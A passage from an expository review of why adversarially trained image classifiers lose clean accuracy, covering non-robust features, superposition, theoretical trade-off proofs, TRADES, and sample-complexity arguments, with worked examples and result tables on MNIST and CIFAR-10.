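Standard training on the robust set, without adversarial examples, produced a network that withstood almost half of the attacks at the smaller budget. This is far less protection than adversarial training gives, but it shows that the training images alone can make a large difference. The robust set may partly pass on the behaviour of the network that produced it. However, other architectures trained on the set gave the same results, so it does not simply encode that network's weights.

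Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from non-robust features alone. They perturbed each training photograph until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. The perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. Networks trained on it still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each wrong class was the next one in the list after the true class. A network that had learned only the visible objects in the second set would have mislabelled nearly every test photograph.

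These results support the idea that adversarial training loses accuracy by discarding patterns that predict the label. They do not show how much accuracy it must lose, because non-robust features can be informative and still add little to what the robust ones provide. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple distribution in which perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are both possible, but standard training still finds a non-robust classifier.

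Not all adversarial examples depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are generally useful. They built robust and non-robust sets by the same recipe and used them for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels before a simple classifier is added on top. With one such method on CIFAR-10, training on the robust set gave 79% of the accuracy of training on ordinary images, while the non-robust set gave only 43%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific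 to one way of learning. This matters less for the trade-off, because it concerns networks trained with labels, and the shortcuts do raise the accuracy of those networks.

More damagingly, they also found that networks trained on the robust set had only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Part of the shortfall may come from the change of norm, since Ilyas and colleagues designed their set for ℓ2 attacks.

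### Superposition

A newer explanation attributes the weakness to how a network stores features. In what is called superposition, a layer with n units can represent more than n features by giving each one a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works well when few features are active at once, but activating one feature also slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many features that each overlap slightly with a target feature, and the small effects add up.

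Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was zero in the data. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in the non-robust example network as in the robust one.

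For real images, Gorton and Lewis used other researchers' ResNet18 networks, which had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. The features in such a network can't be counted directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, as expected if those networks have less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

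The evidence from ResNet18 fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues just as well. If adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition should fall. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes as a result. They suggest that the relabelled training sets worked because the perturbations contained mixtures of useful features. They also suggest that robust networks are less accurate because they have less superposition and therefore less capacity.

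In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test with artificial data. When their network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, its class directions no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They also altered the data by changing which inputs tended to be active together. An attack made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time when inputs were independent, but 98% of the time when they were strongly patterned, because in that case separately trained networks had arranged their features in nearly the same way.

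Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary. Neither group trained networks on smoothed or saturated images, so whether superposition explains the results of Ding and colleagues remains untested.

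### Separating the causes

When the network, training method and budget stay fixed and robust accuracy changes by 20 or 30 points, the alteration to the data must have caused most of the change. It is much harder to find out which part of the alteration was responsible. Edge detection, for example, removes texture and also makes every pixel binary. Even in Gorton and Lewis's toy network, making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition.

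Combining changes more carefully could separate some of these causes. Saturated CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, have both larger distances between classes and a clear gap between light and dark values. Shrinking their contrast to one seventh around mid-grey would bring every pair of photographs seven times closer together. But at p = 16, the two values nearest the middle would still be 0.464 and 0.536, too far from 0.5 for an attacker with a budget of 8/255 to push either across. The rounding classifier would keep its robust accuracy of 80.3%, so that accuracy cannot depend on the larger distances.

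These experiments can show that high robust accuracy is achievable on an altered dataset. Low robust accuracy is weaker evidence that it is unachievable, because a better network or training method might do well on the same images. Only a mathematical proof can show that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a given distribution.

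## Proofs that some distributions force a trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness trade off for an artificial distribution with two classes. The distribution has one feature that an attacker can barely change and thousands whose relationship to the class the attacker can reverse. When the one feature and the others point to different classes, every classifier must follow one or the other. Later proofs reached different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the data or the classifier.

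### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature takes only the values +1 and −1 and agrees with the label with probability p. The other d features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that leans very slightly towards the label:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_d₊₁ ~ N(ηy, 1), independently

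With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, leaving a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if it misses its mean by at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that outputs its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

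An attacker who moves every weak feature by η towards the wrong class brings its mean to zero and leaves only noise. Moving it by 2η changes the mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features are distributed as if the label were reversed, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. In this example 2η is 0.06, which is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. The same attack cannot change the sign of x₁, which would have to move by at least 1.

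### A limit on every classifier

The theorem covers all classifiers, however they combine x₁ with the weak features. Its proof depends on what a classifier does when x₁ indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. Let B be the probability that the classifier predicts the label indicated by x₁ in this case, and let A be the probability that it rejects the label when x₁ and the weak features agree on it.

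On clean data the weak features always lean towards the true label. Conflicts therefore arise only when x₁ is wrong, and siding with x₁ is then a mistake:

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

After an attack of size 2η the weak features always lean towards the wrong label. Conflicts now arise whenever x₁ is right, and siding with it gives the correct answer:

accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

A and B are the same in both formulas because an attacked conflict looks just like a clean one. If the clean error is at most δ and p is at least 1/2, it follows that

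robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.95 and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. Conflicts make up 5% of the clean data, so it can side with x₁ in at most one conflict out of five without exceeding its 1% error. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of the data, and getting a fifth of them right gives 19%. Other clean accuracies give these limits:

| Clean accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy (p = 0.95) |
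| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves the values in the last row, 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. Above 95% clean accuracy, each extra point lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

The theorem requires a budget of at least 2η and a p below 1, since a perfect x₁ would never conflict with the label. The trade-off comes from the distribution itself, so more training data cannot remove it. The proof does not assume linearity, although Morris and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about linear classifiers. A second theorem does concern linear classifiers. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a standard support vector machine has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the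 weak features and has clean and robust accuracy of p.

### Classes that follow bell curves

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifiers for classes with Gaussian distributions and found trade-offs that grow as the class sizes become more unequal. For a one-dimensional example, suppose two classes have means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.5. The attack has the same effect as moving both means 0.5 closer to zero. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0 with or without an attacker, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Robust accuracy (69%) is nevertheless 15 points below clean accuracy (84%).

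If the class at −1 makes up 90% of the data, the best cut moves from 1.10 without an attacker to 2.20 with one. This lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1% and raises robust accuracy from 87.8% to 90.1%. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so unequal class sizes cannot explain its trade-off. Trade-offs can also have other causes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves for a family of Gaussian models that adversarial training can leave clean error a fixed amount above the minimum, even with unlimited data.

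### Boundary error and TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* starts by dividing robust error into natural error and boundary error, where boundary error is the clean-robust gap. This division holds for any classifier on any data, so it does not by itself imply a trade-off.

The paper adds an example in which lowering one kind of error raises the other. The data are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its natural error is 0%, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

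No classifier has a lower robust error here. Each point in a negative stripe can be paired with the point ε further along, in the next positive stripe, and an attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier can give that midpoint only one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two. The trade-off depends on the budget being as wide as the stripes. If the stripes were ten times as wide as the budget, the classifier that follows them would have a robust error of about 20%.

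The training method that came out of this analysis is called TRADES. It minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalises any change that an attacker can cause in the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. Ordinary adversarial training has no such separation, since it uses only the loss on attacked images. In TRADES the weight 1/λ works as a dial between accuracy and stability:

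| Weight 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust (ε = 0.1) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust (ε = 0.031) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range. These results come from one method with one network per dataset, so they show a trade-off but not that the data force it.

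### Are the classifiers too simple?

People seem to recognise pictures despite small changes to the pixels. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) therefore assumed that robust classifiers exist. He proposed that training fails to find them because they may have to be more complex than classifiers that are accurate but not robust.

In his first example, each of n features equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can add the features and predict the sign of the sum. With n = 22,500, the sum averages 450 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 1/2 can shift the sum by 11,250, far more than enough to reverse it. But every clean feature is exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier that first rounds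 each feature to the nearer of the two, as with binary images, is still right 99.87% of the time.

A linear classifier cannot round. For those that pick some of the features and add them with equal weight, Nakkiran proved that

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

The exponent γ depends on the budget but not on the number of features. At a budget of 1/2 it is about 0.17, so a clean error of 1% implies a robust error of more than 50%. The actual robust error is much higher, because a classifier has to add about 13,500 features to reach a clean error of 1%, and the attacker can move all of them.

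Rounding adds very little to a classifier, so Nakkiran constructed a second example in which robustness requires far more computation. The first feature determines the label because it is ε for one class and 0 for the other. The remaining features are n binary digits that also determine the label, but only through a calculation whose length grows exponentially with n. A standard classifier can use the first feature alone and make no errors. An attacker who can change the input by up to ε can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to do the long calculation. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for current networks would have the same effect.

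A more complex classifier would not help with Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because the attack leaves information about the true label only in x₁. The two papers' theorems are therefore compatible, although the papers give different explanations of what limits real classifiers.

### How far robust training moves the boundary

In October 2026 Morris and colleagues allowed every possible classifier and asked how far the most robust one can be from the Bayes classifier. Let A₀ be the region that the Bayes classifier labels positive, and A_ε the region for a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. Within any bounded part of the space,

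distance(A_ε, A₀) ≤ C₀ · √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners

distance(A_ε, A₀) ≤ C₁ · ε if it is smooth

The distance is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region.

The square root comes from cutting corners off the decision boundary. An attacker can push nearby images across the boundary from either side, so for a small budget ε the robust error is roughly the clean error plus an amount proportional to ε times the boundary's length. Cutting off a corner of size r shortens the boundary, which lowers this added amount by about εr. It also raises the clean error by about r³, since the area cut off grows as r² and the Bayes classifier's advantage there grows as r. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. For a smooth boundary, which has no corners, a similar calculation gives a shift of about ε.

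The theorem assumes two classes with continuous probability densities and no region without data. It also assumes that, near the boundary, the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. In the smooth case, C₁ typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and for CIFAR-10 that number times the budget is about 96. No two images can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. The bound still improves on an earlier one of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which comes to 0.999 for CIFAR-10.

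For a finite training set, the theorem requires at least about ε^(−Cd) samples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. Even with C = 1.5, CIFAR-10's dimension and perturbation budget give a number with more than 6,900 digits, while the dataset has only 50,000 training images. This version also assumes that any image in the region could belong to either class. Its extension to norms such as ℓ∞ relies on a lemma that ChatGPT 5.6 first proved.

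Two classifiers can have boundaries that are close together and still differ in accuracy. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features and p = 0.95, the Bayes classifier follows the average of the weak features unless that average is within 0.005 of zero, and it is right about 99.95% of the time. The robust classifier follows x₁ and is right 95% of the time. They disagree on about 5% of inputs, and a typical input on which they disagree is only 0.025 from the Bayes boundary, within the attacker's budget of 0.06. The theorem does not formally cover this distribution, because x₁ has only two possible values, but the example shows that a thin layer around a boundary can contain a large share of high-dimensional data.

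### Binarising the constructed data

Ding and colleagues binarised photographs, and the same can be done to the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues. If each weak feature is replaced with its sign before the attacker acts, each sign agrees with the label 51.2% of the time, and a majority vote of all 10,000 is right 99.2% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before voting keeps its 99.2% accuracy under attack. On the original data, no classifier with 99.2% clean accuracy could have more than 16% robust accuracy. The binarised data are almost the same as Nakkiran's first example.

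The weak-feature explanation therefore predicts that binarising removes the gap between clean and robust accuracy, and that clean accuracy stays high if the signs keep enough information. On MNIST they evidently keep enough. On CIFAR-10 the gap also disappears, but clean accuracy falls to 80.3%.

This explanation also fits the odd result at saturation level 16, where adversarial training almost closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy but still lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. In the artificial model, a classifier that relies on x₁ alone also has lower clean accuracy and no gap. Whether a colour value lies above or below the middle would correspond to x₁, and the faint shading would correspond to the weak features. On the original photographs, however, the adversarially trained network has a gap of 42.2 points. The adversarially trained classifier in the artificial model has no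 gap, so something else must contribute to the gap on photographs.

Nakkiran's argument also predicts the result of binarising, because rounding is then the only extra complexity a classifier needs to be robust. The argument is less convincing for the original photographs, since the widest network withstood attacks on most of its training images. The division of robust error behind TRADES gives no prediction about binarising, because it holds whatever values its terms take. The theorem of Morris and colleagues gives none either, because it requires a continuous density and binarised images are isolated points.

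### From artificial data to photographs

A proof about one constructed distribution can refute the general claim that enough data and a large enough network always make accuracy and robustness compatible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore presents the trade-off as occurring on some distributions. Experiments are needed to determine whether distributions of photographs are among them.

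The sizes in the model are at least plausible. Suppose the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a mean shifted by 0.0135 towards the correct class. Averaging them would be enough for 99.87% accuracy, and an attacker could reverse the shift by changing each value by 0.027, just under the usual limit of 0.031. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so averaging would cancel less noise and the signals would have to be stronger.

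Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7. Under attack, a pixel helps such a classifier only if its average agreement with the label exceeds the attack budget. Adversarial training gave weight only to strongly correlated pixels. On the training images, it lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. The published test figures contain an error, because the network's robust accuracy is listed as higher than its clean accuracy. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, which supports the idea that the weakly correlated pixels cause the fragility.

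A larger budget should make more features unusable, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did fall, from 92.2% with standard training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Making half of each training batch clean images raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%, so the loss is not just due to a lack of clean training images. Other causes could produce the same pattern, though. The relabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues are more direct evidence that photographs contain fragile but predictive features.

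Human vision is weaker evidence against a forced trade-off than Nakkiran thinks. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that a robust classifier can be fairly accurate, not that it can match the best standard one.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* raises a more serious objection, that the classes in the artificial model overlap. The model's Gaussian features have no outer limit and x₁ is sometimes wrong, so an attacker can turn an input from one class into an ordinary member of the other. If every image is more than twice the attacker's budget away from every image of another class, no attacker can do this, and a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust exists. However, the proof assumes full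 knowledge of where each class lies, which a network has to infer from its training images.

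## Proofs and experiments that blame too little data

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network has to learn it from a limited number of examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification can require many more examples than accurate classification, which would explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on new photographs than on training photographs. Other researchers have since used a shortage of data to explain the loss of clean accuracy too.

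### From one example to many

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres, θ and −θ, in d dimensions:

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I), with y = +1 or −1 equally likely

The centre θ has length √d, so a typical feature's mean has a magnitude of about 1. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The attacker can move each feature by up to 1/4, which is too little to reverse a typical feature's mean, so a robust classifier exists. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, by contrast, the attacker can reverse a typical feature's mean.

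One labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get the weights, w = yx, and classifies each new input by the sign of its weighted sum. If d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1, a single feature has the right sign only 57% of the time. But the weighted sum averages 10,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so it has the right sign 99.7% of the time.

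An attacker can shift this sum by ε times the total size of the weights. If the learner knew θ exactly, the weights would total 10,000, and an attacker with ε = 0.25 could remove only 2,500 of the 10,000. Weights copied from one example consist mostly of noise and total about 48,500, so the same attacker can remove 12,100 and reverse the typical answer. Averaging several examples cancels some of the noise:

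| Examples averaged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ε = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The number of examples required, n, grows with the dimension, d. Averaging n examples leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight, so the attacker can subtract roughly 0.8εσd/√n from a sum of d. The sum stays positive only if n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² can grow in proportion to √d, n has to grow in proportion to ε²√d.

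Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has a robust error of almost 50% on average over possible centres θ. Their proof uses an attacker who sees the same examples as the learner and computes the best estimate of the two centres. With few examples, every entry of this estimate is probably smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, after which the training examples no longer help to tell the classes apart. This attack doesn't depend on the classifier, so it works equally well against every network trained on those examples.

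The theorem gives no figure for real photographs, because its constants are unspecified and photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, √d is only 55. Schmidt and colleagues also note that real images may contain less noise than the model assumes, and that a learner with built-in knowledge about images could need fewer examples. The model also has no trade-off when data is unlimited, since the direction θ is best both with and without an attacker.

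### Features with only two values

MNIST seems to contradict this result, because networks learn to classify its digits robustly from 60,000 examples. Schmidt and colleagues therefore analysed a Bernoulli model, in which every feature is either +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are black or white. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns of +1s and −1s, and each feature of an example matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ.

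One example is again enough for high clean accuracy. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, two examples of the same class agree on about 5,200 features, four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance. But a linear classifier built from one example is fragile, because its sum averages only 400 and an attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reduce that average to zero. Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers in this model also need many more examples to become robust, and that no number of examples gives them a low robust error once the budget exceeds 3τ.

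Rounding every feature to −1 or +1 before adding them up removes the need for extra data. The earlier argument about rounding showed that a robust classifier exists for binary images, and in the Bernoulli model a learner who rounds can find one from a single example. Binarised MNIST fits this well, since the network that Ding and colleagues trained on it resisted attacks almost as often on new digits as on training digits.

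### Training on part of a dataset

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same effect in real images by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size, they plotted the best test accuracy any network reached, with and without attacks. On all three datasets, networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images.

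SVHN gives the clearest evidence because it is large enough for the accuracy curves to flatten. As the training set grew, clean accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did, although the attacks had budgets of only 1/255 to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the images ran out before the curves flattened.

The researchers also tested the idea behind the Bernoulli model by replacing the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed filters:

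ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(1 − x − ε)

The left-hand filter removes the attacker's changes to black pixels, as the learned filters in Mądry and colleagues' networks did, and the right-hand one does the same for white pixels. With these filters, the networks needed significantly fewer training digits to reach good robust accuracy. An ordinary first layer could have learned the same filters, so building them in only saved the network from having to learn thresholds from examples. On CIFAR-10, where colour values don't fall into two groups, thresholding filters made no significant difference.

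### How correct examples can raise clean error

These results concern robust accuracy and do not explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) noted that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either standard or adversarial training label 100% of the unaltered training photographs correctly. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy only on photographs that the network has not seen.

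They reproduced the effect in a simple task where the learner predicts one number from another. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the right output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so 2.9, 3 and 3.1 should all give 3. The ideal curve is a staircase, but a straight line is also right at every whole number. A learner biased towards smooth curves finds the line from a few examples.

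Adversarial training also requires the curve to be flat around each example. With only 40 examples, the learner produces an irregular staircase that is often wrong at whole numbers it hasn't seen. With 25,000 examples, which cover every step, adversarial training gives a lower error than standard training. The fitting method always finds the best curve for its objective, so the failure with 40 examples comes from too little data rather than a faulty search.

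If the correct output is the same for every input, the robust curve is as simple as the ordinary one, and adversarial training helps at every sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar result on MNIST. Adversarial training lowered clean error, especially when there were few training digits. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite, which Raghunathan and colleagues attributed to different starting weights.

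In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) then worked out exactly when correctly labelled extra examples raise clean error in linear regression. Suppose the right answer is always the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1, then choosing the smallest weights that fit it gives (0, 0, 1).

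The attacker can now add (1, 1, −1) to any input. This never changes the right answer, because the changes to the first and third features cancel. Robust training therefore adds the altered example (1, 1, 0), also with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1/2, 1/2, 1). The first weight has moved closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct at 0, is now wrong.

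Whether clean error rises depends on how much each feature varies. For uncorrelated features with a mean of zero, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5 if the first has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 9, but falls from 1 to 0.5 if both have a variance of 1. The harm also disappears once the training examples cover every direction, because they then determine all the weights. The attacker's change in this example is large, and the theory covers any change that preserves the right answer, so neither shows how often small changes to photographs have this effect.

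### Self-training with unlabelled photographs

Unlabelled inputs can reduce the harm because they show which features vary most. In robust self-training, a standard classifier labels many unlabelled inputs. A new classifier then learns to match both these labels and the true labels of the original examples, while staying stable under attack.

In the three-feature example, this method chooses the weights (0.9, 0.1, 1) and reduces the error to 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard classifier it started from, and its robust error equals its clean error.

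For CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The table shows clean and robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under a 20-step attack, before and after adding these photographs:

| Training method | Clean, labelled only | Robust, labelled only | Clean, with unlabelled | Robust, with unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
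| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra unlabelled photographs, adversarial training gains 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points of robust accuracy. Standard training also improves with them, to 96.4% clean accuracy, so the remaining gap should be measured from that figure. The gap in clean accuracy shrinks by about two fifths for both robust methods, from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES.

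Both kinds of training image matter. Another method used the unlabelled photographs only to make predictions stable and did not train the network to match any labels on them. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy but only 83.2% clean accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled photographs grows. They think this suggests the trade-off could vanish with unlimited data. The trend supports them, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, and over that range it is hard to tell a loss that shrinks towards zero from one that levels off at two or three percentage points.

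Training for stability does not always reduce clean accuracy. When the researchers trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%. A rotated picture of a cat still shows what a cat looks like, so training on it may also help a network classify ordinary photographs.

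### A robust rule that takes too many examples to learn

The extra need for data is far larger in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024). The paper's "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn, but no method can learn robustness from a realistic number of examples.

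Each input has d features. All but the last are random, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature gives the label away in a faint signal of size δ:

y = φ(x₁, …, x_d₋₁) and x_d = δy

A classifier that uses only the sign of the last feature is always right on clean data. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the others. Given φ, the rule that determines the label from these other features, it can round them to ±1 and always get the label right. But φ can be any rule, and the label of one combination gives no information about the labels of the others.

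For a training set of n examples, Prach and Lampert choose d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, this gives 23 features, and the 22 strong ones have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, the learner can only guess once the attacker has erased the faint feature, so average robust accuracy is below 51%. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so the required data grow exponentially with the number of features.

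Nakkiran's second example has the same structure, but its rule takes too long to compute, whereas the rule here takes too many examples to learn. The result also depends on φ having no pattern. Similar photographs usually show similar things, so a network can learn much more from each photograph than its label.

Saturation would make this artificial task easy. If each feature were replaced by its sign, +1 or −1, before the attacker acted, the faint feature would be as strong as the others, and a classifier could safely use it to predict the label. The classifier could then learn to be robust even with the small amount of data that makes this impossible without saturation.

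Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough if the features lie between 0 and 1 and a classifier exists that withstands ℓ∞ changes of size δ. Such a classifier can exist only if the classes are at least 2δ apart. With 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples, where d is the number of features, nearly every new input has a training example of its own class within δ, and copying the label of the nearest example gives 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2. For CIFAR-10's dimensions and the usual budget of 8/255, the formula gives a number with 3,701 digits. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it can't be used to estimate how many photographs a good network would need.

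### More photographs, more certified accuracy

Prach and Lampert tested whether data also limit robustness on real images. Their experiments use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, so the figures are not comparable with those for ℓ∞ attacks. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times that budget.

They measured certified accuracy with networks whose outputs cannot change by more than their inputs do. If the score for the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2 times the attack budget, no permitted attack can change the prediction. They trained these networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation equal.

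Certified accuracy rose by about five percentage points with each doubling of the training set, reaching about 62% with all 50,000 photographs. If that trend continued, six more doublings, to 3.2 million photographs, would bring it to 92%. The gains would probably shrink somewhat, because on MNIST the curve flattened as accuracy approached its maximum. Training longer on the same photographs helped much less than adding more photographs.

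To explain the slow, steady gain, Prach and Lampert measured how the distance from a test photograph to its nearest training photograph changes with the size of the training set. The distance shrinks as if the photographs had about 28 dimensions, so doubling the data brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer. They estimate that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ photographs to find neighbours at a distance of about 1. Networks clearly generalise better than a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the estimate shows how little can be gained from closer neighbours alone.

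The networks were large enough to fit their training data. When trained without the random crops and flips that usually limit overfitting, one of them had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training photographs, even at a budget of 1, seven times the usual budget. It did far worse on test photographs. Another network design reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, so the design could achieve either, but no single setting achieved both. The version with 61.7% certified accuracy had only 76.8% clean accuracy.

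### Faint directions in CIFAR-10

The artificial task combined strong features that are hard to learn from with a faint one that gives the answer away. Prach and Lampert looked for a similar mixture in CIFAR-10 by splitting the photographs into principal components, which are 3,072 perpendicular directions ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. The early components vary most. They then trained networks on photographs rebuilt from only some of the components:

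| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard training, clean test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training | Certified accuracy, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
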